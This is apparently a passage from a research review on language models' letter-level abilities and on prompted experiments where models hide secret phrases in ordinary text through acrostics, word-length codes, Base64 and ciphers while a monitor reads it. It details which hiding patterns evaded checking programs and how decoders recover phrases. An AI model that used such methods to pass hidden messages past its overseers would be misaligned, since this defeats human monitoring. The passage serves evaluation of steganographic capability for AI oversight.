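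Without examples or reasoning, the models gave the right length for 97.7% of English words that were one token long, but for only 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. The difference is probably due to word length, since English words with that many tokens are usually long, and long words are hard for other reasons. That would explain the apparent conflict with the result for random strings, where more tokens went with better answers, and with *CharBench*, where the number of tokens hardly mattered for counting a letter. The comparison between words and random strings is better evidence about the tokenizer because it holds length constant. The 97.7% figure is also based on only 44 items.

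Most of these percentages would be poor in a word-length code, though they would be excellent in a spelling test. In the code that Tailor and colleagues describe, a twelve-letter message depends on 96 word lengths. If a model judged each one with 96.5% accuracy, the score of Qwen3.6-27B on English words without reasoning, it would get all 96 right only 3% of the time. Many of the mistakes are also off by one letter, which always changes the symbol because it changes whether the count is even or odd. Gemma4-31B, for example, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10.

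With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes on 200 English words. This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that a long message would get through without errors. A model that is right 98.5% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score on 200 words, and it would get 96 lengths right only 23% of the time. On the other hand, the test words came from a dictionary list that includes "osphresiology" and "verisimilarly", while an encoder can write with short, common words.

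### Letters at a given position in a long text

All eight models failed one task in *SyntaxBench* almost completely. They had to copy out the text between two given character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. After four examples, GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model, scored highest, at 6.75%. No other model scored above 0.5%.

The English documents had 2,128 characters on average. To find character 1,400, a model has to add up the lengths of a few hundred tokens, including spaces and punctuation, and a single mistake shifts every later position. A scheme that hid its symbols at fixed character positions would therefore be almost useless between models of this kind, unless they could run code. Acrostics avoid this problem because the start of each sentence or line is marked in the text, so the decoder doesn't have to count characters to find it.

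Other tasks were nearly solved. In 97% to 100% of cases, the larger models correctly judged whether a word contains a given letter, the task on which Gemma2-9B had done so badly. Gemma4-31B, from the same family, answered 98.8% correctly for English words. It is more than three times as large as Gemma2-9B and two generations newer, so the comparison does not show whether size or generation accounts for the improvement.

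### Reasoning before the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can spell the word, number the letters and then answer. Larni and colleagues found that reasoning helps with some letter tasks and hurts with others. It took Qwen3.6-27B from 98.0% to 100% on string lengths, with words and random strings combined. When the task was to recognise palindromes, words that read the same backwards, the result depended on the prompt:

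| Examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, the model recognised 91% of true palindromes without reasoning and 77% with it. It almost never mistook other words for palindromes, with or without reasoning.

The paper also reports that reasoning made practically no difference to Gemma4-31B, but the model may not have reasoned in either mode. Its scores in the two modes were nearly identical, and the average number of reasoning tokens recorded for it was zero. The zero could also be a recording error, since some entries for GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers tested only with reasoning, show zero as well. The comparison for DeepSeek-R1-32B is also unclear, because the "off" setting did not stop that model from reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B is therefore the only model in the study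 that gives a clear comparison.

How the model reasons seems to matter more than whether it reasons. When Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a general instruction to work step by step, it inserted letters correctly only 5.0% of the time, down from 15.9% with a single example. The procedure that made the model spell the word first raised its accuracy to 89.8%.

A model's visible reasoning can reveal a hidden message. Scores without reasoning are therefore the better guide to whether it can hide one when a monitor reads everything the model writes, while scores with reasoning are the better guide when part of the text stays private.

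### Newer models, larger models and special training

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TASE*, compared more than 30 models with native speakers on ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. Some tasks concern letters or the parts of Chinese and Korean characters, and others concern whole words. One asks for characters drawn as a grid of dots. The average scores on the English tasks show how OpenAI's models changed over about two years:

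| | English average |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.9% |
| o3 | 86.7% |
| Humans | 91.5% |

The jump came with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning was not enough by itself, since DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, reached 60.1%. The gap between o3 and people was wider across all three languages, with o3 scoring 75.5% and people 98.2% in counting the letters of English words or the parts of Chinese and Korean characters.

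Model size predicted skill poorly. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 21.9% over all tasks and languages, while Qwen2.5-72B, a previous-generation model eighteen times as large, averaged 16.0%. Within the Qwen3 family, going from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters added only eight percentage points. In *CharBench*, Mistral-7B likewise counted letters better than Llama-3.3-70B.

Targeted training had a larger effect. Zhao and colleagues generated practice questions for their tasks and trained Qwen2.5-14B on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Its average score rose from 11.7% to 20.4%, overtaking the 72-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 4.9% to 27.2% on counting the words in a sentence and writing sentences of an exact length, and from 20.6% to 32.3% on counting letters and parts of characters.

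A developer therefore can't infer a model's skill with letters from its size, or assume that the skill will stay the same after further training. Practice questions are very easy to produce, and a developer might include them in training simply because users make fun of models that miscount the letters in "strawberry". Letter tests would then be a weaker warning sign, because a model's score might rise through practice without any change in its ability to hide messages.

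### Ciphers and encodings

An encoder may make a message unreadable before hiding it. The simplest way is a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places, so a becomes n and n becomes a. In April 2026, Sweigart gave several chatbots a sentence in ROT13 that asked them to call the writer Christopher (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). OpenAI's Instant 5.2, DeepSeek's Instant model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all did so without being given the key.

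Sweigart concludes that even models without deep thinking can read such text. But the OpenAI model thought for 7 seconds, and DeepSeek's thought for 21, converting the sentence letter by letter. The test therefore shows what models can do when they can write out intermediate steps. One sentence is also very little evidence. ROT13 is by far the most familiar shift, and a reader who has decoded "CAN YOU UNDERSTAND" can guess much of the rest.

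*Base64Bench*, published in October 2025, is a harder and much larger test. Base64 is a standard way to write computer data with 64 ordinary characters. It takes three characters of the original at a time and regroups their 24 bits into four new characters. Two of the four each depend on parts of two neighbouring originals, so a model can't convert the text one letter at a time as it can with ROT13. Each model had to encode and decode 1,700 strings, ranging from common words to long random sequences, without using tools or writing out its reasoning.

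Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted 75.9% of the strings without a mistake, Claude Sonnet 4 converted 73.7%, and GPT-5, with its reasoning at the lowest setting, converted 65.8%. Many of the other answers were almost right. When answers 95% similar to the target counted as correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6%.

Memory can explain some of this, since base64 is common on the internet. Small models converted familiar words but failed on random strings, as expected if they had memorised fragments. The larger models also converted some random strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded random strings of about 130 characters perfectly 42% of the time and decoded them perfectly 58% of the time. If mistakes were independent, this would require about 99.3% accuracy per character for encoding and 99.6% for decoding. For comparison, GPT-4o located letters in short words with about 65% accuracy.

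The models differ, but the size of the gap suggests that skill with letters varies by task. A model can be very accurate at a conversion it saw many times in training and unreliable at a question that looks simpler. Turning a message into symbols is therefore unlikely to be what stops a capable model from hiding it. Base64 doesn't hide anything, though, so the encoder would still have to place the symbols in ordinary text.

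Most models in *Base64Bench* decoded better than they encoded. When two copies of the same model exchange encoded messages, the sender may therefore be worse at encoding them than the receiver is at decoding them, so a monitor somewhat less capable than the sender might still read them.

Safety filters left gaps in both tests. *Base64Bench* has no scores for Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because these models refused the task or the filters blocked it too often. In Sweigart's test, a filter stopped the conversation with Claude Opus 4.6. A blocked conversation doesn't show that a model lacks the skill, and the missing models were among the most capable of their time.

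### Letters and natural text at the same time

In a spelling test, the model is given a word and answers questions about its letters. To encode a hidden message, it has to find a word that, for example, begins with r and also fits the surrounding text. None of the tests described here measures that ability. Larni and colleagues deliberately excluded both encoding and writing under constraints, and they tested no closed commercial models and no models above 32 billion parameters.

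The closest test is the length task in *TASE*, which partly involves writing a sentence with an exact number of words. People scored 98.2% on the task as a whole and o3 scored 93.7%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 37.6% and Claude Opus 4 only 28.7%. These two models write fluently, so their difficulty must be in keeping to a number, whether they are counting or writing. However, the task sets no topic, and its scores combine the counting questions with the writing.

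Scores on isolated questions could overstate what an encoder can do, because a test question about one word lacks the added difficulties of encoding. A model that hides a message while answering a user's question has to keep track of the message, the rule and its place in the message as it writes. It also can't change a word once it has produced the token.

The same scores could also understate a model's ability to hide messages. A model hiding a message can choose its own words, which it can't do in a test. It only has to get the initial of one suitable word right at each point, and thousands of words begin with r. If tokenization makes it unreliable on the letters of "measurement", it can write "size" instead. A model that misses a third of the letters in *CharBench* might therefore still produce a flawless acrostic.

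## What models store about the letters in a word

A model that names the wrong letter may lack information about the word's spelling, or it may have the information and fail to use it. If the information is missing, the model can't use hidden-message schemes that depend on it until a developer trains the model differently. If the model has the information but doesn't use it, a better prompt or some practice might be enough. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from test scores, so they have looked at the numbers inside the models.

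### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each token starts as its embedding, and every layer computes a new list of numbers for it, drawing on the tokens that came before. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from such a list. To detect whether a token starts with s, for example, a linear probe multiplies each number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

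score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*x*₄₀₉₆ + *b*

A positive score means yes. The researchers fit the weights on words with known answers, then test the probe on other words. The model doesn't change. If the probe does well on the new words, the lists contain something that correlates with an initial s.

A probe that seems to detect a letter may be detecting something correlated with it. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, point out that about 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe that detected adverbs would seem to detect y's. They also trained probes on random numbers instead of the model's embeddings. These did no better than guessing, while the probes for GPT-J scored 93.7 out of 100. This control shows that the information comes from the model, but it doesn't rule out the adverb shortcut.

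Length is another shortcut, since a longer token is more likely to contain any given letter. Sato and Sasano (2026) compared only tokens of matching length in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, and accuracy for GPT-J fell from 88.0% to 84.0%. They add that the earlier score of 93.7 seems to be for the letter z alone, and that the average over the alphabet is lower.

### Clues that pass for letters

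Acharya and colleagues measured how well such shortcuts work on their own. They trained simple predictors that had no access to the model and saw only a word's length and an unordered list of its letters. A long word that contains g, i and n, for instance, probably ends in g. These predictors named the last letter correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 14.5% for always guessing the most common last letter. The researchers call the best result from such predictors the floor and count only what a probe achieves above it.

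The floor revealed a fault in the researchers' counting task. They had chosen equal numbers of examples for each answer, but only fairly long words can contain a letter three times, so length alone gave the right count 43.9% of the time. Balancing the lengths left other clues. About half of the questions with the answer "three" were about the letter e, and in a word without repeated letters the answer is always "one". With three examples in the prompt, probes beat the floor in only 2 of 16 models on the original task, but in 14 of 16 after the researchers removed these clues.

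### Letters stored with the word

The 16 models in this experiment have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and come from seven families, all with downloadable weights. The researchers gave them eleven tasks, each with 800 examples built on English words of three to nine letters. One type of prompt posed a question, such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". Another only mentioned the word, as in "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." A model's internal states at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in the second type of prompt the states at "cat" reflect little besides the word itself.

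The table gives the average probe accuracy above the floor, in percentage points, for prompts without examples:

| Property | Floor | At the word, no question | End of prompt, no question | End of prompt, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7% | +50.8 | +43.6 | +53.7 |
| Last letter | 54.7% | +31.4 | +11.5 | +35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2% | +16.5 | +8.4 | +28.3 |
| Word length | 36.3% | +0.3 | +2.9 | +19.3 |

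In every model, probes could read the first, last and most frequent letter at the word's own tokens. About 70% of this signal was already in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The share was lowest for first letters, at 53% to 56%.

Some of the signal for last letters may not reflect spelling. The test words were new to the probe, but it may have seen their final tokens in training. A probe that learns from one word that the token "ing" goes with g will get every other word ending in that token right. Holding back tokens as well as words would test for this, but Acharya and colleagues did not do so.

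Embeddings can pick up spelling because a token's letters are related to how it is used. Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered text to study this relationship. On normal text, a probe predicted whether a token contained a given letter with 66.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When they replaced each token with a fixed random string, which breaks the link between spelling and meaning, accuracy fell to 53.8%. When they scrambled every letter anew at each occurrence, accuracy was still 58.2%. The tokenizer joins letters in a fixed order of priority, so the letters in one token affect which tokens can follow it, even in scrambled text.

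Larger models did not reliably store more information about letters. The correlation between model size and the signal at the word was 0.47 for last letters, −0.05 for the most frequent letter and −0.16 for first letters. There may be a modest increase for last letters, but with only 16 models, a correlation of 0.47 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Kaushal and Mahowald had found that larger models did better, but the models they compared also differed in tokenizer and training data, and several were smaller than the smallest one in the newer experiment. Storage may grow among very small models and then level off. Developers can also add letter information directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* did this and found gains at every model size tested.

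### What the question adds

Model size does matter at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. To isolate the signal that the question adds, Acharya and colleagues subtracted the result for the sentence that asks nothing from the result for the question. For each tenfold increase in parameters, this signal grew by 12.6 points for the last letter, 19.2 points for the most frequent letter and 14.0 points for the letter at a given position. It also grew by 9.4 points for the letter before another letter, but there the probes beat the floor in only 3 of the 16 models.

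All of this growth happened in the later layers. About a tenth of the way through the network, the signal rose slightly in every model, perhaps because early layers copy the word's spelling to the neighbouring token. Past the halfway point it rose again, and by much more in large models. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was less readable at the end of the question than at the word itself (25.7 points above the floor against 30.7), but in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, it was more readable (43.4 against 34.4).

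Larger models therefore appear to make more letter information available on demand, without storing more of it. Acharya and colleagues leave the cause open. A large model may combine the spellings of a word's tokens, work out information it had not stored, or convert stored information into a form that a linear probe can read. Some growth should also occur simply because larger models answer better. The last layers determine the next token, so when a model is about to give the right letter, a probe will usually find that letter in those layers.

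The question has to be fairly specific. About 70% of the added signal for last letters appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter, while asking about another property of the word's letters contributed just 8%. Asking before the model reaches the word doesn't help much either. It made letters slightly easier to read at the word's own tokens, but so did changing "The word" to "In the word". First letters are an exception, since about 80% of their signal at the end of the prompt was there without any question. That favours acrostics over schemes that use other letters, both for a decoder and for anyone else who reads the text.

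How far the trend continues is unknown. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the most advanced systems, and none of the models wrote out any reasoning. The 16 models are also related to one another and differ in training as well as size, so the correlation with size may partly reflect better training.

### Word length

Probes found almost no information about a word's length at the word's own tokens, beyond what can be inferred from the list of its letters. After a question with three examples, probes could read the length at the end of the prompt with an accuracy 38.3 points above the floor. The models thus seem to work out a word's length only when it is needed, which is a disadvantage for word-length codes.

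Models do store something about length, though. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line and whether the next word will fit. They found that each token's embedding contains its length, and they traced how the first two layers add these lengths into a running count. When they replaced the count with one from a different point in the line, the model changed where it broke the line.

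The two results are compatible if models store the length of each token and have to add the lengths up for words with several tokens. Acharya and colleagues did not separate single-token words from multi-token words, and they used only linear probes, so they may also have missed some stored lengths.

A running character count like Haiku's is too imprecise for a code based on word length. Probes read the count with a typical error of five characters on lines of up to 150. That is accurate enough to detect when a line is near its end, but not to tell odd from even. The count is more precise when it is small, so a model might do better on a single short word.

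### Spelling a word out

To spell out a message, a model needs every letter of each word, not only the first. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, examined where four models with about 7 billion parameters get the later letters. Llama-3-8B correctly spelled 94.4% of its single tokens of at least five letters, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% of its own.

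Probes on the embeddings recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the models, but were less accurate for each later letter. In Amber, they did badly even on the first letter. The embeddings therefore don't fully account for the models' spelling.

Hiraoka and Inui then probed every layer while the models were spelling. To probe for the third letter of "token", for example, they read the internal states just after the model had received "t o". The probes' accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dropped in the middle ones, then jumped, and was nearly perfect by the end in most of the models. In Llama-3-8B, the jump came a little before the halfway point. In three of the four models, it came at the layer that gave the most weight to the original token, which suggests that the model retrieves the later letters there.

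Ordinary prediction may explain part of the jump, since few letters other than n make sense after "t o k e", and the probes on the embeddings didn't have the preceding letters to work from. Either way, the models seem to rebuild the later letters as they write the word out. If so, a scheme based on the third letter of each word would work worst when the encoder can't spell its words openly before choosing them.

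### Whether the models use what they store

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) stresses that a probe can detect information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the information and see whether the model's answer changes.

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in embedding space. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, MW and JB added the direction for a random letter to the embeddings of 100 tokens. In about 94% of 300 trials, GPT-J then named the new letter as the token's first. It often still defined the word correctly, so the change had not erased the word's meaning. Removing the direction for the true first letter had much less effect. GPT-J still named that letter for 94.5% of tokens, so it must have other ways to find the first letter.

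Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found similar evidence in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. When they switched off an internal component that responds to the word "short", the model's preference for the answer S fell sharply. Switching it off made little difference after they removed the "starts with S" direction from the component.

The evidence about counting is weaker. According to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, models often compute the right count and then suppress it in their last layers. Its probes recovered the count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model gave the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percentage points.

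Both findings have other possible explanations. The probes had no baseline for comparison, and they were trained on equal numbers of words for each count, so word length could have revealed part of the answer. The paper measured suppression only on questions the models got wrong, where the wrong answer must score higher than the right one by the last layer, whether or not the right one ever scored well.

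Acharya and colleagues, who did use a floor, also found that probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. On the corrected counting task, the difference was about 10 percentage points in both small and large models. For last letters, it was 42 points in the three smallest models and 1 point in the three largest, where the probes were already close to 100% and could hardly score higher. These differences may overstate how much a better prompt could improve the models' answers, because each probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples and the models got only three.

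## Prompted tests of hidden messages

Researchers have tested whether models can use their information about letters to hide messages. They told a model to hide a message in its answer, then checked whether a decoder, usually another copy of the same model, could recover it. The models had no special training in hiding messages.

### Early tests with GPT-4

Motwani and colleagues listed the capabilities that secure schemes require and also tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In one test, each model had to encode a text and then decode the result. GPT-4 recovered the original text 92% of the time with Base64 and 54% of the time with a Caesar cipher. GPT-3.5 succeeded once in 100 attempts with the Caesar cipher, and the other models never did.

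*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) set a harder decoding test for 18 models, most of them from 2024. Each model saw three texts with their encrypted versions and had to work out the rule, then decrypt a new text without a single wrong character. The texts averaged 134 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 45% over nine ciphers, while GPT-4o scored below 10%. Results varied widely by cipher, with Claude decrypting 83% of texts in ROT13 but only 7% of texts in which neighbouring characters had swapped places. A person would find both easy with a pencil, but ROT13 is common on the internet, and swapping characters requires a model to keep track of their positions.

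Motwani and colleagues gave GPT-4 a text, a key and a description of the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used encryption method that puts data through many rounds of arithmetic. GPT-4 didn't encrypt or decrypt anything correctly. When it could run Python code, it generated its own key and encrypted the text with standard software.

In a test of actual hiding, an encoder had to pass a secret word to a decoder through text that a monitor also read. All three were copies of the same model. The encoder and decoder, but not the monitor, had a paragraph from a recent Wikipedia article. A trial succeeded if the decoder named the word and the monitor didn't detect it.

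| Model | Caesar cipher | Base64 | Hidden word passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 92% | 26% |

Scores rose with the models' general ability, but not always with size. Llama 2 70B did no better than Llama 2 7B, and Mixtral, which is smaller than Llama 2 70B, beat both.

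The table also contains early evidence that a model can hide messages even if it is weak with letters. Mixtral couldn't complete either cipher, yet it passed the secret word in 16% of trials. In the published example, the secret word was "jellyfish" and the shared paragraph was about a musician called Bou. The encoder praised his songs and compared them to a sea creature drifting with the current. The decoder identified the sea as a theme missing from the shared paragraph and guessed the word from it, so neither model had to spell anything. The monitor answered "Bou" and explained that the initials of four song titles spell the name, but they don't.

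A theme can only hint at a word, so this method is of little use for sending an exact sentence. A single success rate also doesn't show why the other 74% of GPT-4's trials failed. The encoder may have hidden the word badly, the decoder may have guessed wrong, or the monitor may have noticed.

### Where o3-mini failed

In 2025, researchers broke the process down for o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They gave it a list of numbers to use as a secret key and asked it to hide a short message in an innocent-looking text. The model had to choose how to encrypt and hide the message, and it couldn't run code. The decoder had the same numbers, and another model acted as the monitor.

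The encoder often made simple mistakes while encrypting the message letter by letter, but decryption rarely went wrong once the decoder had found the right method. The researchers named unaided text manipulation as one of the largest obstacles, along with the models' inability to come up with a key that other models couldn't guess.

They suspected that decoding is easier because the correct result is ordinary language, which a language model can predict easily. Each correctly decrypted letter makes the next one easier to predict. Encrypted text looks random, so the encoder gets no similar help from earlier letters. The decoder also sometimes decrypted the message twice to check the result. *Base64Bench* likewise found that most of the models it tested were better at decoding than encoding.

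Some failures did not involve letters. The encoder often ignored the key, so a reader without the key could decode the message just as easily. It also often used hiding methods as basic as an acrostic. Models from DeepSeek and Google decoded o3-mini's messages as well as o3-mini did, so being the same model gave the decoder no advantage. The breakdown of failures is approximate because o3-mini sorted the transcripts into these categories.

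### Checking the text as well as the answer

Tailor and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash to hide phrases such as "serene lakes", with one to four words and at most 20 characters, in answers to everyday requests. The models could reason privately before answering. Each model wrote 400 texts under each of six rules, for a total of 7,200. A program, not a model, then checked what each text contained, using the rule and a note about the length of the phrase.

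The program also had the phrase, so it could check whether the text contained it. A match means that a reader with the right method could reconstruct the phrase, although the encoder may not have intended that method. If the program finds nothing, the text may still contain the phrase in a form that the program doesn't check for.

The table shows how many of 400 texts contained the phrase in the form the program first looked for, followed by how many phrases the decoder recovered.

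| Rule | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial of every sentence | 221 / 316 | 210 / 243 | 374 / 395 |
| Initial of every other sentence | 262 / 288 | 17 / 35 | 338 / 380 |
| Base64 | 352 / 345 | 329 / 330 | 210 / 341 |
| Hexadecimal (two symbols per character) | 197 / 290 | 323 / 324 | 81 / 343 |
| Binary (eight digits per character) | 0 / 20 | 32 / 52 | 0 / 331 |
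| Letter substitution | 85 / 152 | 275 / 286 | 25 / 350 |

The high numbers for Base64 are less alarming than they look because, for the last four rules, the program first searched the answer for the encoded string itself. A Base64 string in the middle of travel advice isn't well hidden. These successes confirm earlier findings that the models can encode and decode.

### Single letters and complete phrases

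The two rules about sentence initials specify where every letter belongs, so the program could grade single letters as well as complete phrases. When every sentence carried a letter, GPT-5.4-mini got 78.2% of the letters right and the complete phrase right in 210 of 400 texts (52.5%).

That is far more than the formula *p*^*L* predicts. If mistakes were independent, a twelve-letter phrase would be complete with a probability of

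0.782¹² ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Short phrases can't explain the difference, because even a three-letter phrase would be complete only 48% of the time. The mistakes must therefore cluster in certain texts. Since 52.5% of the texts were perfect, the others must have had about 54% of their letters right on average:

0.525 × 1 + 0.475 × 0.54 ≈ 0.78

Texts that stop too early would produce this pattern, because a missing sentence counts as a wrong letter. Length can matter a lot when the rule uses every other sentence, since a phrase of *L* letters then needs at least 2*L* − 1 sentences, or 23 for twelve letters. Under this rule, only 17 of GPT-5.4-mini's 400 texts were correct, but 337 were too short to hold the phrase.

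| Model | Texts long enough | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 310 | 262 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63 | 17 | 27% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 372 | 338 | 91% |

GPT-5.4-mini usually failed even when the text was long enough. It could find words with the right initials, since it did so for more than three quarters of the letters under the simpler rule. Its main problem was following the rule through a long text.

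Claude-Haiku-4.5's results also suggest that poor spelling did not cause its failures. It placed the complete phrase more often under the rule with alternating sentences (262 texts) than under the simpler one (221 texts), although both use the same letters. In a separate run of the simpler rule, its imperfect texts had only about 22% of their letters in the right place on average. A poor speller would probably get most letters right and miss a few, whereas Claude more often seems not to have followed the rule at all.

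The *p*^*L* formula still describes mistakes that occur one letter at a time, but these results show that a model's average accuracy per letter can be a poor guide to how often it encodes a complete phrase correctly. Under the formula, GPT-5.4-mini's 78.2% accuracy per letter would have suggested that it would rarely succeed, but more than half of its acrostics were perfect.

### Patterns nobody asked for

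The binary, hexadecimal, Base64 and substitution rules specify how to encode the phrase, but not how to place the result in the text. Gemini-3.5-Flash rarely just wrote out the encoded string. Under the binary rule, the program found no strings of zeros and ones in the model's 400 texts, but the decoder still recovered 331 phrases.

When Tailor and colleagues examined the texts, they found that the words themselves could be read as digits. Some texts followed the code of odd and even word lengths. In others, each digit depended on whether a word began with a letter from the first or second half of the alphabet. The researchers added six patterns of this kind to the program, which then found the phrase in 706 more texts. Gemini had written 675 of them, Claude 23 and GPT-5.4-mini eight.

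Because a text can be read in so many ways, a program might find phrases by accident. The researchers therefore searched 1,500 texts for phrases that the encoder had not been prompted to hide, and found none.

The texts based on word lengths are remarkable given how badly models do on such codes in theory. "Serene lakes" has twelve characters, including the space, so encoding it takes 96 words of the right length. Gemini wrote 153 texts whose word lengths encoded the phrase. Even if it had tried this pattern in all 400 texts, it would have needed about 99% accuracy per word to succeed that often with twelve-character phrases.

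Gemini could reason privately before writing the answer and, unlike a model in a spelling test, could choose easy words. In the published example, nearly every word has three to five letters. This makes the prose awkward, with phrases such as "the grand show they play each event with its great size".

The additional patterns also changed the ranking of the models. The original checks found the phrase in 49.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's texts, the highest rate, and in 42.8% of Gemini's, the lowest. With the new patterns, Gemini's rate rose to 71.0%, the highest, while GPT-5.4-mini's stayed at about 50%. A developer who relied on the original checks would have wrongly concluded that Gemini was the least capable encoder.

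Decoders still recovered 946 phrases from texts in which the program found neither the phrase in plain words nor any of the patterns it searches for. Some of these texts may use patterns that nobody has thought of, and in others the decoder may have completed a damaged phrase.

### Reading the symbols and rebuilding the phrase

Tailor and colleagues compared the three models as decoders by giving them the same 158 texts, each with a phrase encoded in odd and even word lengths. The models were told only that the rule was binary, so they had to work out that the word lengths encoded the digits. Gemini, which had written 153 of the texts, recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude one. A model that failed may have missed the pattern, miscounted letters, or been unable to turn the digits back into a phrase.

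To separate these causes, the researchers used 72 of Gemini's texts, twelve for each of the six patterns. They told GPT-5.4-mini and Claude which pattern to use and where the message began and ended, and asked them only to extract the symbols. In separate requests, they gave each model a list of symbols and asked it to reconstruct the phrase.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude-Haiku-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted every symbol correctly | 29 of 72 | 31 of 72 |
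| Rebuilt the phrase from its own symbols | 29 of 72 | 25 of 72 |
| Rebuilt the phrase from the correct symbols | 72 of 72 | 56 of 72 |

Neither model read the complete list of odd and even word lengths correctly in any of the twelve texts. When given the correct digits, GPT-5.4-mini rebuilt all twelve phrases and Claude rebuilt eleven. GPT-5.4-mini's failures therefore all came from extracting the digits from the text. Claude had some trouble with reconstruction too, but more with extraction.

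This is the clearest sign in the study that character-level skill limits hidden communication. The number of symbols seems to matter as much as the type, however. Four of the patterns use word initials, which models generally handle well. They differ in how many words they need for each character of the phrase:

| How the initials carry the phrase | Symbols for 12 characters | GPT-5.4-mini extracted | Claude-Haiku-4.5 extracted |
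|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted letters | about 12 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Base64 symbols | 16 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Hexadecimal digits | 24 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Binary digits | 96 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The *p*^*L* formula works rather well here. Binary needs four times as many symbols as hexadecimal, so independent mistakes would reduce a success rate of 7 in 12 to (7/12)⁴, or 12%, and Claude's 6 in 12 to 6%. Each rate predicts about one success in twelve texts, and the models achieved zero and one. With so few texts, the agreement may be partly luck, and the patterns differ in more than length. But scattered mistakes, such as a skipped word, are plausible when a model reads a long list, whereas a model that loses track of the rule while encoding ruins the whole text.

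Part of Claude's poor result on the 158 texts came from not finding the pattern. On the 72 texts, it recovered five phrases with the original instructions and 57 when the researchers explained how to extract the symbols. GPT-5.4-mini improved less, from 16 to 30, and failed to recover eight phrases that it had recovered with the original instructions.

These numbers don't estimate how often such decoders would succeed in practice. The researchers chose equal numbers of texts for each pattern, all written by Gemini, and used the hidden phrase to find where the message began and ended. A real decoder would have to find those boundaries without knowing the phrase.

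### Repair by guessing

A decoder can also return the right phrase from a text that doesn't quite contain it. Under the two rules about sentence initials, the decoders recovered 294 phrases from texts where at least one letter wasn't in its required place. In 59 other texts, every letter was in place but the decoder didn't recover the phrase.

A decoder can also recover a phrase from misplaced letters without guessing. If the encoder fails to skip every other sentence, the letters still spell out the phrase, and a decoder might notice. This may be why Gemini recovered 56 of the 62 phrases it had misplaced under the alternating-sentence rule.

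Tailor and colleagues tested more directly whether Gemini reads what is actually in a text. They edited 60 of Gemini's texts in three ways each, keeping the visible meaning about the same. One edit reworded the text without changing the hidden phrase, one replaced the whole phrase, and one changed a single character of it. They then dropped edits that failed their checks.

| Edit to the hidden phrase | Usable texts | Returned the original | Returned the edited phrase | Returned something else |
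|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 59 | – | 1 |
| Whole phrase replaced | 49 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| One character changed | 58 | 44 | 4 | 10 |

Gemini must have taken information from the hidden symbols, since it followed nearly every complete replacement. But when the new phrase differed by only one letter, it usually returned the old one. It changed "meeia molds us" back to "media molds us", and it read "pcean trash", a damaged version of "ocean trash", as "pecan trash". It did follow the change from "virtual care here" to "virtual case here", where both phrases are made of real words.

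These examples suggest that the model corrects strange spellings to something more likely, just as small models wrote "movies" for "moviesq" in the tests by Xiong and colleagues. But Gemini also returned "tolar is clean" unchanged, so this doesn't explain every case. Tailor and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause. The correction could happen while the model reads the symbols or afterwards.

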